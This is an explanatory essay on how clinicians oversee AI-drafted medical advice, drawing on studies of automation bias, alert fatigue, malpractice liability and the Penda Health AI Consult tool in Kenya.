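Even a good draft may save no time if the physician feels obliged to check all of it. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports on how well patients with chronic diseases were following their treatment. They changed only about 8% of the text and found no safety-critical problems, but rated the time saved at 4.8 on a ten-point scale, where 5 meant the same as writing the report by hand. The researchers call this an "accountability paradox", because physicians who remain responsible for a report must check all of it however accurate the AI is. The pilot was tiny, and the physicians' ratings are a weak substitute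 for timing them.

If a thorough check often takes about as long as doing the work, a large time saving could mean that doctors aren't checking thoroughly. A hospital that reports such a saving from AI advice on diagnosis or treatment should find out which steps its doctors have stopped doing.

### What doctors miss in practice

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors would catch dangerous mistakes in drafted replies. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the design. The researchers recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington and gave each of them 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four drafts contained errors, listed in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*:

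- a typing error in the name of a drug
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, whose illness the draft treated as a stomach bug

*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (Epocrates, 2025) reports that 13 to 15 of 20 doctors missed each of four errors in AI-drafted patient messages. On average, a doctor missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Seven to nine of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited.

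For each of the four errors, at least four doctors edited the draft and still left the mistake in. A hospital that treated edits as proof of review would have counted these doctors as careful reviewers. The doctors' own impressions were no more reliable, since 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use.

Inattention seems more likely than lack of knowledge to explain at least part of this. Some of the doctors may not have known the latest vaccine advice, but a family doctor would normally know the warning signs of a blood clot, or of diabetic ketoacidosis in a child. The study cannot confirm this explanation, because every doctor saw AI drafts, and some might have missed the same signs when writing their own replies. It was also a small simulation in which no patient could come to harm.

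Reviewers catch some kinds of error much better than others. *For the record* cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A reviewer can see a misheard word on the page, but the drafts about the blood clot and the sick child were dangerous because of what they left out.

### When the advice comes first

A recommendation can also influence a doctor's thinking before she checks it. Suppose a patient is short of breath and the system suggests asthma. The doctor may ask about wheezing and pollen, but not about last week's long flight, which would point to a clot in the lung. When she later reviews the recommendation, asthma seems to fit because most of the evidence she has gathered is about asthma. Psychologists call this pull towards the first piece of information anchoring.

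Archie Cotterill, a trainee clinical scientist in Britain's National Health Service, argues in an essay for the computing institute BCS that approval by a senior clinician does not reliably solve this problem. If the system leaves out a possibility at the start, the senior clinician will also miss it unless she works through the case from the beginning.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested advice given while the doctor is still asking questions. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, based on 40 deliberately difficult cases. In 140 of the consultations, chosen at random, an AI system transcribed the conversation and displayed questions to ask and a changing list of possible diagnoses. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with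 Medsys AI, which makes the system.

Overall, after statistical adjustment, the doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the system and 62.3% without it. But on the easiest quarter of the cases, they did about 8 percentage points worse with the system. That result is exploratory, though it makes sense that doctors would have less to gain on cases they could already solve.

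The system's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the assisted consultations, and the doctor gave the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of them (56.9%). Doctors who could not see the suggestions made the same mistake in 19 of 47 cases (40.4%), so many of the doctors who seemed to follow bad advice would have been wrong anyway. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

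Consultations took 35 seconds (10.7%) longer with the system. That would add about 12 minutes over 20 patients, far less than the full check described above would take. The doctors may have glanced at the suggestions while they talked, without verifying them. The system also seemed to help less when a doctor had completed more consultations in the previous two hours, but this too could be chance.

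All the assisted doctors saw suggestions during the consultation, so the experiment cannot show whether later suggestions would have been better. A direct test would randomly assign doctors to see the advice either before or after writing down their own diagnosis. Cusacovich and colleagues suggest that the benefit may depend on how clinicians and AI work together, citing a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues of workflows in which the two collaborate on a diagnosis.

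Other evidence suggests that forming a view first only partly protects clinicians. In the skin disease study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors first answered alone, but when the system was wrong they still gave up about a third of their right answers. Cotterill cites a study in which nearly two-thirds of clinicians who had decided against treating a simulated patient changed their minds when the AI disagreed.

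Asking the doctor to go first also uses up much of the time that AI is supposed to save, because she has to work out the whole case herself. It could still be worthwhile for high-stakes decisions, because she would have her own answer to compare with the recommendation, and the hospital could see when the AI had changed her mind. Hospitals can also move the review to a quieter time, as in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), where Google's system takes the history and a doctor reviews the case later.

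### Rare errors and repeated warnings

As a system improves, each hour of checking finds fewer errors. If one recommendation in 200 is wrong and a full check takes ten minutes, a doctor who catches every error spends about 33 hours checking for each one she finds. If she catches only half, she spends about 67 hours. Few people could sustain that with patients waiting. A doctor who gradually checks less may also get no sign that she is taking a risk, since nearly everything she approves is correct.

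AHRQ notes that people are more likely to over-rely on automation when they are rushed or overloaded. Hospitals often introduce AI to reduce clinicians' mental workload, but clinicians may have to review its output less carefully to feel that benefit.

Biro and colleagues thought that long runs of sound drafts might have made the doctors in their simulation less watchful. But the simulation had only 18 messages, and more than one in five drafts contained a serious error. Doctors who see one error in 200 recommendations could well be less alert than those in the simulation.

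A hospital could add warnings to keep doctors alert, but too many can cause alert fatigue, in which clinicians start to dismiss alerts because most earlier ones did not matter. If software flagged 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of sound ones, and one recommendation in 200 were wrong, about 25 of every 26 warnings would be false alarms. A doctor who receives 20 recommendations a day would see about two warnings daily, but a genuine one only about every two and a half working weeks. If she gets used to dismissing false alarms, she may dismiss the genuine warning too.

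Gao and colleagues got false alarms of this kind when they used another LLM, GPT-4.1, to look for errors in their tool's output. They checked a subset by hand and found that the patient's chart supported most of the claims GPT-4.1 had flagged as errors.

*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, by Pan, Liu and Liu, proposes reserving compulsory pauses for high-risk decisions and using less disruptive cues elsewhere. It also proposes that hospitals monitor how often clinicians bypass the safeguards and how burdensome they find them. It reports no measurements of alert fatigue.

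### Warnings from other models

Qazi and colleagues found earlier that planted errors lowered the scores of AI-trained physicians. They have since tested warning cues in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026. They randomly divided 72 AI-trained physicians into two groups and gave both the same six written cases. The physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, but the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in those for three of the cases.

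One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Beside each recommendation, they saw a numerical rating and a coloured light for that case. In the trial's registration, the researchers planned to have three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rate their confidence in the recommendation. The average rating would set the colour:

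- **Red:** below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on the medical tests
- **Orange:** above its usual accuracy but below 100%
- **Green:** 100%

Reviewers graded the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The cues probably helped, but the benefit could range from slight to substantial.

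The 7.6-point figure covers all six cases, so it does not measure how much better the physicians became at rejecting wrong advice. A physician who grew suspicious of all the advice might do better on the cases with planted errors and worse when the advice was right. The physicians also saw both cues together, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the general reminder from that of the coloured lights.

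Conditions were also more favourable than in most clinics. The planned session allowed about 75 minutes for six cases, or more than 12 minutes each, which is enough for the full check in the table. As in the earlier trial, half the recommendations were wrong, so the lights might lose their effect in a clinic where nearly all the advice was correct.

Averaging the ratings could also hide a useful warning. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%. Two models rate a recommendation 100%, and the third rates it 60% because it has found a real error. The average is about 87%, so the light is orange instead of red.

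If a red light makes a physician reopen the record and work out the diagnosis herself, she is still overseeing the recommendation, and the other models have only helped her decide where to look. But if she approves everything with a green light, she is leaving the oversight to those models. A total score cannot distinguish between these two habits. Researchers could tell them apart by putting a green light beside some wrong recommendations and counting how many physicians still rejected them.

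Relying on other models is riskier if they make the same mistakes as the one they are checking. One of the three raters, GPT-5.1, also wrote the advice. It may have detected the planted errors fairly easily because they were not its own. It would probably be worse at spotting its own errors, and the other two models may miss some of the same ones.

Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 recommendations wrong, and a doctor working without cues catches 25 of them. With cues, she catches 80% of the flagged errors but only 20% of the rest, because the lack of a warning reassures her. If the checking models flag 40 of the 50 errors, she catches 34. If they tend to miss the same errors the first model makes and flag only 20, she catches 22, three fewer than without cues.

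### Checking only the risky cases

If doctors do not have three hours a day for checking, hospitals may have to decide which recommendations get a full review. Zhang and colleagues call for selective verification, and Pan and colleagues describe how a hospital might organise it. The hospital would consider how much harm a wrong recommendation could do, whether the harm could be undone, how urgent the decision was and how uncertain the AI was. It would also consider whether the AI and the clinician disagreed, and whether bias against a group of patients was plausible. Low-risk outputs would get a brief check. For high-risk outputs, the doctor would have to reason independently and confirm in writing that she had done so, and some of these outputs would also go to a second reviewer.

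This could save a lot of time. If 4 of the day's 20 recommendations got the full ten-minute check and the other 16 got a minute each, the doctor would spend about 57 minutes checking instead of 3 hours 23 minutes.

But Pan and colleagues' examples suggest a smaller time saving for substantive recommendations. They put summaries and draft notes in a lightly checked tier, but require independent reasoning for a list of possible diagnoses. They would not delegate a final diagnosis or choice of treatment to AI. Under these rules, most of the day's 20 recommendations might need a nearly full check, and most of the time saved would come from paperwork.

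More seriously, an error nobody flags gets no proper review. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, the drafted reply about the child with diabetic ketoacidosis described a stomach bug. A filter that judged risk from the draft would probably have sent it for only a brief check, because the error made the case look low-risk. It would be safer to judge risk from the patient's message, for example by flagging any child who is vomiting and unusually thirsty, whatever the AI suggests.

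Zhang and colleagues built a rule of this kind into their system. If a patient with high blood pressure misses the required daily readings, the software marks the case as urgent even if the AI classifies it as stable. Such rules can catch errors that the AI misses, but only those involving dangers that somebody anticipated.

Hospitals could instead let clinicians choose what to check. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, tested with 46 clinicians an AI summary in which clicking on a sentence opens the matching line in the patient's notes. The clinicians found it easy to use and liked being able to check only the statements that seemed important or unexpected. The researchers, one of whom is from the vendor, assessed usability but did not measure how long checking took or how many errors clinicians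 found. Because clinicians can click only on what the summary includes, they could still miss information it left out.

A hospital could estimate how many errors its filter misses by fully checking a random sample of the unflagged recommendations. Each doctor would spend about nine more minutes a day if she fully checked one of her 16 unflagged recommendations. Ten doctors would complete roughly 2,200 of these checks in a year of 220 working days, enough for a rough estimate. The hospital could use that estimate to decide whether to flag more cases, but 15 of every 16 unflagged errors would still have had only a one-minute check.

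## Are clinicians free to reject a recommendation?

The third condition, decisional authority, is that a doctor who spots an error must be free to act on it. Most rules let her override the system, but she may hesitate if doing so takes extra time, annoys a senior colleague or could count against her in court.

### A right that can be costly to use

Clinicians' formal right to reject a recommendation is well established. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, cite guidance from the WHO and the American Medical Association that, like Article 14 of the EU AI Act, calls for a human to be able to override an AI system. They complain that such documents rarely specify when clinicians should do so, leaving them to work it out themselves.

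The most obvious obstacle to rejecting a recommendation is time. If accepting one takes a click but rejecting it takes four minutes of rewriting orders and phoning a pharmacist, a doctor who rejects three a day loses 12 minutes. If her clinic judges her by how many patients she sees, she may reject only the worst recommendations. The order form can also make accepting easier. When it already contains the recommended dose, a doctor accepts that dose by changing nothing. Some forms may also require a written reason only for rejections, a difference a hospital could remove by requiring a reason for either choice.

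A junior doctor may think a recommendation is wrong but know that her consultant expects the team to follow the system. To reject the recommendation, she has to go against both the consultant and the system. A nurse may know the patient better than either doctor but have no authority to change the order.

Clinicians also have little say over which system they work with. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* notes that frontline staff may have only late or advisory influence over a system's purpose, its trade-offs and the conditions for changing or withdrawing it. It adds that once a tool is part of routine care, choosing not to use it can have as many consequences as using it. A doctor can reject a bad recommendation, but she usually can't stop the system from repeating it or delay an update she thinks will make it worse. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for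 medicine* (Shao, Scheideman and colleagues, 2026) adds that clinicians might suspect their hospital of choosing a tool for efficiency or profit instead of accuracy.

Professional norms may also change. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "professional exigibility" for the point at which a validated tool is so established and accessible that others can reasonably expect a clinician to consider it. A clinician can consider advice without following it, but one who departs from a widely used system may increasingly have to explain why. For now, clinicians also face some pressure not to use AI. Shao and colleagues cite a survey in which peers took a negative view of clinicians who used generative AI to verify or make decisions.

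The best evidence of pressure on clinicians comes from interviews and is limited. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, doctors discussing AI in psychiatry worried about their legal position if they departed from its recommendations. One asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* found in older interviews that clinicians feared a lawsuit if they did not act on a model's warning or acted too slowly. One thought the risk would be lower if a whole care team could see the warning.

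These interviews show what clinicians fear but don't measure how often that fear changed a decision, and the second set was about risk scores rather than LLM advice. The argument about targets, defaults and rank is mostly inferred from how clinics work. A hospital could test part of it by randomly varying whether staff must give a reason for rejecting a recommendation, then comparing how many errors planted in the recommendations they reject.

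### How following or rejecting advice can lead to a lawsuit

In both American and German law, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, explain, a malpractice claim generally requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty and an injury that the breach caused. A doctor's legal risk therefore depends on how her decision turns out. Take an LLM that advises on whether a man with an irregular heartbeat should have a blood thinner. There are four possible cases:

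- **She follows right advice.** He takes the drug and avoids a stroke. He has no injury to sue over.
- **She follows wrong advice.** He takes the drug and bleeds badly, because the system ignored an old stomach ulcer. If he sues, the court has to decide whether a reasonably careful doctor would have prescribed it. She can point to the system's advice, but he can reply that the ulcer was in his record.
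- **She rejects right advice.** She withholds the drug and he has a stroke. His lawyer can show that the hospital's own software recommended the treatment that might have prevented it.
- **She rejects wrong advice.** She withholds the drug and he never bleeds. He has no claim, and probably nobody notices that she protected him.

Only the second and third cases expose her to a lawsuit, but she cannot avoid both by habit. If she always follows the system, she will sometimes follow wrong advice, and if she often rejects it, she will sometimes reject right advice. It may also be easy to prove that she rejected the advice, since *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions permanently store AI findings with the patient's images.

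The legally safest choice for a clinician may not be the best one for her patient. Suppose that either following or rejecting the advice will harm him, but not both, and that the possible harms are equally serious. Suppose also that courts would find her liable 40% of the time for following wrong advice and 60% of the time for rejecting right advice. For his sake, she should reject advice that is more than 50% likely to be wrong. To minimise her legal risk, she should reject it only if it is more than 60% likely to be wrong. If the likelihood is between 50% and 60%, she has a legal reason to follow advice she believes is probably wrong.

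Those liability rates are invented. Legal scholars had instead expected doctors to face more liability for following unusual AI advice, because malpractice law tends to favour standard care.

### Whom mock jurors blame

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested that prediction on a sample of American adults in March 2020. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large, and the doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. The researchers excluded about a third of the responses, mostly from people who failed comprehension checks,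 and analysed the remaining 1,356.

Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, whereas American juries choose between the two sides' experts. The table groups average ratings by the dose the doctor gave.

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
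|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | about 6.1 | 5.31 |

In 2020, Americans rated the same treatment 1.22 points lower if the doctor had gone against the AI, whichever dose she gave. Giving the unusual dose lowered the rating by only 0.68 points. By 2023, the penalty for going against the AI had fallen to 0.42 points. Tacconelli and colleagues describe their result as a replication, and the pattern is the same, but the penalty was only about a third as large. Every group rated the doctor higher when she agreed with the AI, although the difference could be due to chance for German adults judging the unusual dose and for physicians judging the standard one.

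Both teams conclude that malpractice law may not discourage doctors from following AI and may even encourage it. That is more reassuring for hospitals that want doctors to use AI than for anyone relying on doctors to correct it. The doctor received the lowest rating when the AI recommended standard care and she rejected it, yet this is often when a clinician's knowledge of the patient is most useful.

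Even with this penalty, participants did not generally treat a rejection as unreasonable. All but one of the averages were above 4, the midpoint of the scale. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's overall legal risk depends on how likely she is to cause harm. If she is very confident that the advice would injure the patient, rejecting it could be safer for both of them.

Experiments on medical images have found a similar pattern. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 participants judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. AZmed, which sells radiology AI, reports in its blog post *ai radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* that the abnormality was either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and that 72.9% of participants judged against the radiologist when the AI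 had flagged it. Michael Bernstein, the lead researcher, said that missing something the AI correctly finds could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they learned how often the AI made mistakes. This makes sense because a radiologist has a better excuse for dismissing a warning from a system that often raises false alarms. A hospital that wants its doctors to feel free to disagree with an AI could therefore measure and publish the AI's error rates.

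The same team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working mattered. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. Nearly 75% thought he had failed in his duty of care if he reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% if he reviewed it twice, even though he reached the same wrong conclusion in both cases. A second look might help patients if it lets the radiologist form his own view. But a hospital could also require it mainly because it looks careful, even if it takes time he needs for other scans. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the study, told Radiology Business in *Medical malpractice and AI* that such results could help hospitals decide whether to direct doctors to follow a particular workflow.

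None of these experiments involved an LLM. Tobia and Tacconelli tested a dosing tool, and the Brown researchers tested systems that read images. An LLM can leave a persuasive written argument for the advice a doctor rejected, which might make jurors harsher, but jurors who know that LLMs invent facts might be more forgiving. The participants in the dosing experiments also judged alone, without hearing from opposing experts. They rated only the doctor, so the results don't show how they would have divided the blame among the doctor, the hospital and the developer.

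### No settled rule for advice from an LLM

A search found no court rulings on a clinician who followed or rejected an LLM's advice. Jackman's *ChatGPT vs. MD* likewise reports that no malpractice case on public record settles who is liable when an autonomous AI system is the main source of medical advice. Until courts rule on such cases, doctors and their insurers have to rely on general malpractice law and experiments like these.

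*A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI* (Small, 2026) reports that Scott Winters asked ChatGPT about his dizzy spells and that it told him they were "not something dangerous". He later went to hospital with a life-threatening blood clot in the lung, and is suing OpenAI for negligence and the unauthorised practice of medicine. A judgment could clarify what a developer owes to its users, but it would not necessarily settle what happens when a clinician passes on or rejects the same advice, because Winters got the advice directly from the chatbot.

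### Blame without control

Even if jurors are fairly forgiving, it may be unfair that the clinician is the one on trial. *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) argues that she may absorb liability for an AI system the way a heat sink absorbs heat. She had little influence over the system's design and cannot see how it reaches its recommendations, but she may be held legally responsible because she makes the final decision.

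Lawton and colleagues explain why an injured patient in England would probably sue the doctor instead of the developer. To claim against the developer, the patient would have to identify and prove a defect in the product, which is difficult and expensive when the software is opaque. The main product liability statute dates from 1987 and appears not to cover software supplied without hardware. Liability under it also depends on the product's condition when it was supplied, so the statute might not cover a fault introduced by a later update. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence. If it succeeds, her employer must pay (vicarious liability), so the patient can expect to receive any compensation the court awards.

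*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that it matters whom the patient sues, even though the hospital usually pays, because a lawsuit can damage a clinician professionally and personally, and a developer who faces no liability has less reason to fix its product. Vicarious liability also depends on the clinician being found at fault. Lawton and colleagues add that clinicians can suffer depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress after a patient comes to harm. Learning from an incident can help them recover, but learning is harder when nobody can explain why the system went wrong.

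*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the same pattern outside medicine. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, and the indirect reading the operators relied on was wrong. They thought there was too much water, so they switched off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored a recurring fault and the designers had hidden essential information from the operators. The operators did make the accident worse, but Elish's point is that the public focused on their mistakes and paid less attention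 to the people who had made those mistakes likely.

Likewise, if a doctor has two minutes to decide and approves the wrong dose, her mistake is easier to see than the decisions that led to it.

The usual reply is that somebody has to make the final decision, and a clinician who must answer for it has good grounds to insist on making it herself. If the hospital carried all the liability, it might require clinicians to get permission before departing from the software's recommendations. If the developer carried it, the contract might cover only clinicians who followed the software's advice. A clinician personally responsible to her patient and licensing board can more easily refuse such restrictions.

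This reply is persuasive about who should decide, but it does not show that one person should carry all the legal risk. Radiologists disagree about this. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm from AI, while another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Lawton and colleagues discuss a proposed insurance scheme in which clinicians and developers would pool the risk. Under either form of sharing, the clinician could still make the final decision.

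Lawton and colleagues propose changing what the system produces. For a patient with diabetes, it might predict blood test results and the risk of a heart attack under each treatment, instead of recommending insulin. The doctor and patient would then choose together. The doctor would have no recommendation to override, and they think she could more fairly accept responsibility for a decision she understood. But the predictions could still be wrong, and she might find it hard to know when to distrust them.

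### When the doctor and the system disagree

A doctor can be free to reject a recommendation and still not know when she should. Pozzi and colleagues examine this problem through a hypothetical case. A 75-year-old patient arrives at an emergency department short of breath, and a scan shows a small clot in the lung. The patient also has kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut, and the guidelines leave room for judgement. A well-tested AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor, Dr Parker, would rather give no drug and watch the patient closely.

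Dr Parker could defer to the system. Some philosophers think this is reasonable because its developers may have trained it on the judgements of many experts. Others treat the system as the better authority and think a doctor who departs from it must justify herself. Pozzi and colleagues reply that researchers often overstate how well AI performs against doctors, and that Dr Parker has evidence the system lacks. She can see that the patient is stable, and she has heard the patient's worries about bleeding after a bad experience with blood thinners.

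The clinician could instead overrule the system and keep her original plan. This keeps responsibility clear, but it discards whatever the system got right. Pozzi and colleagues mention a crash at the Alton Towers theme park in England that seriously injured five people after a human overruled a computerised safety system. They concede that researchers have hardly studied comparable harm in medicine.

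A third option is to ask another doctor, as the philosophers Kempt and Nagel recommend whenever an AI diagnosis contradicts the physician's. Two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility in a way that a doctor and an AI system cannot. But treatment for a clot may be urgent, and the second doctor might suggest another treatment. The rule also doesn't call for a second opinion when the doctor and the system agree on a wrong answer, and their agreement may make the doctor more confident in her mistake. A busy doctor could also avoid the consultation by agreeing with the system.

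Pozzi and colleagues think the right response depends on why Dr Parker and the system disagree, so she should find that out first. The system may lack evidence she has, or the two may give different weight to the same evidence. Their recommendations may also guard against different dangers, since a full dose helps prevent another clot and withholding the drug helps prevent a bleed. Once she knows the reason, she might repeat a test, adjust the dose or ask the patient which risk matters more. In their example, she could settle on a short course of blood thinners.

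This account explains well how disagreement can improve a decision, but a compromise is not automatically safer. A short course might still cause a bleed while doing too little to treat the clot. Pozzi and colleagues also reject any standard procedure for resolving disagreements, which leaves a tired doctor with much the same discretion they criticise in official guidelines. Agreement is weaker evidence for a decision when the system has read the doctor's notes, because it may have picked up her conclusion from them.

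### Whose knowledge counts

A clinician could be free to reject every recommendation and still have no influence over the system that produces them. In *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) therefore consider more than whether a clinician can override a recommendation. They treat control as shared, often unequally, among developers, managers, clinicians and patients. Managers, for instance, may decide whether and how doctors must use a system.

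They adopt a theory of meaningful human control with two requirements. The first, tracking, is that the system and the organisation around it respond to the relevant reasons and values of the people involved, and change when those reasons change. The second, tracing, is that at least one person in the organisation understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its behaviour.

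Pozzi and Santoni de Sio focus on tracking and argue that it fails when people with relevant knowledge are not listened to. Philosophers call this epistemic injustice, which means wronging someone as a person who knows things. One of their examples is AI that supports decisions about pain management. If such a system scored a woman as likely to misuse painkillers, staff might discount her own account of her pain. A doctor who believed her could override the score, but if the hospital never used such overrides to question the score, the next doctor would see the same warning about her.

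This standard demands more than most rules do, because it requires the system to change in response to what clinicians and patients know. Many overrides are mistaken, so not every objection should change the software. A hospital could review repeated overrides, ask the patients and staff involved for their reasons, and give someone the power to have the system corrected or withdrawn. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio warn that consultation alone may achieve little, or even become exploitative, if those in charge can ignore what they hear.

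## Does clinician intervention protect patients?

A doctor can recognise and reject a wrong recommendation without helping the patient. She may act too late, after the pharmacist has handed over the drug, or replace the advice with something worse. The fourth condition, intervention effectiveness, is that her action improves the patient's care in time. Testing this requires evidence from real clinics, and much of the best evidence comes from one group of clinics in Kenya.

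### A tool that comments on the clinician's plan

Penda Health, a private social enterprise, runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor after three years of training and a supervised internship. Vyonne Njeri, one of these officers, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask.

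In February 2024 Penda added AI Consult to its electronic records, a tool that sends the officer's notes, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o and returns comments on the diagnosis, tests and treatment. In the first version, the officer had to press a button and choose the kind of feedback she wanted. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that officers used AI Consult in 56,050 of 258,106 visits (21.7%) over eight months, and that the share rose from 4% to 47%.

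Officers mainly used the button for difficult or unclear cases. But an officer who mistakes a serious illness for a cold doesn't think the case is unclear, so she has no reason to press it. Obong'o and colleagues warn that overconfident clinicians will underuse any tool that responds only when asked.

Since January 2025, a second version has run automatically whenever the officer finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means the AI found no problem. A yellow bell marks advice that the officer can open or ignore. A red warning appears over the record, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing, but she can keep her plan.

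Njeri describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until a yellow AI alert flagged his fast heart rate, which she had overlooked, and instructed her to check his heart. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Her examination was needed to turn the alert into a useful referral.

AI Consult reverses the arrangement that most oversight rules are written for. The officer writes her notes and plan, the AI comments on them, and she decides whether to change anything. She is still overseeing the AI, because any of its comments could be wrong, but she can compare them with her own plan.

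### What harmful advice in the notes means

The harmful recommendations mentioned earlier, in 7.8% of encounters, came from the button version. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. For each visit, they compared the notes the officer wrote before using the tool, the AI's response and the officer's final notes.

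The AI gave harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and the physicians considered 37 of these a major safety concern. The harmful advice appeared in the final notes in 67 of the 115 visits, fully in 25 and partly in 42. But the officers' own first notes raised a safety concern in 547 visits, and the AI's advice helped reduce the risk in 118 of them. The paper's abstract says the risk was fully mitigated in all 118, but its results show that it was fully mitigated in 67 and partly in 51.

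So the tool removed or reduced more risks than it added, but the officers seem to have been poor at choosing between good and bad advice. By the researchers' calculation, they acted on 58% of the harmful advice and only 22% of the beneficial advice. In 362 visits, an officer continued with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the AI.

Officers made no changes in response to the AI in 62% of all visits, so some of the 48 harmful recommendations that stayed out of the notes probably did so because the officer ignored the advice altogether. If officers had ignored the same share of the harmful recommendations, about 71 would have stayed out, so careful review shouldn't be credited for the 48.

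However, the 58% figure probably overstates how badly the officers did. When the researchers re-examined the cases of major concern, they found many were matters of judgement. In most, the AI had failed to object to something, such as an unsuitable treatment, that the officer had already written down. That treatment would have been in the final notes even if she had never pressed the button. One evaluator also contributed 10 of the 37 cases.

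Officers could easily dismiss some of the AI's mistakes using local knowledge. The AI read "FGC", which the officers use for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, though that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. Officers would find it harder to dismiss the most common harmful advice, which was to use an unsuitable medicine.

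Harmful advice in the notes also does not necessarily injure the patient. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) divides the path to injury into five stages: a weakness in the data or design, the AI's output, the clinician's response, a change in care, and harm to the patient. The final notes record the clinician's response and suggest a change in care. Harm occurs only if the patient then takes the drug and it hurts them. An unnecessary antibiotic often does no visible damage, although it can cause an allergic reaction or encourage resistant bacteria.

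Follow-up reviews found no adverse outcomes from the harmful advice. This is only mildly reassuring, because 67 cases are too few to reveal an uncommon injury. If one in 50 such cases led to serious harm, there would be a 26% chance of seeing no serious harm in 67 cases.

The sample also covered only visits in which the officer chose the longest form of feedback. Obong'o and colleagues found that officers chose this form in about 15% of uses, because most preferred a one-paragraph summary. The officers' own ratings would not have revealed a problem with either form, because they rated 31% of the responses and 99.5% of those ratings were positive.

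### Fewer errors, after a lot of coaching

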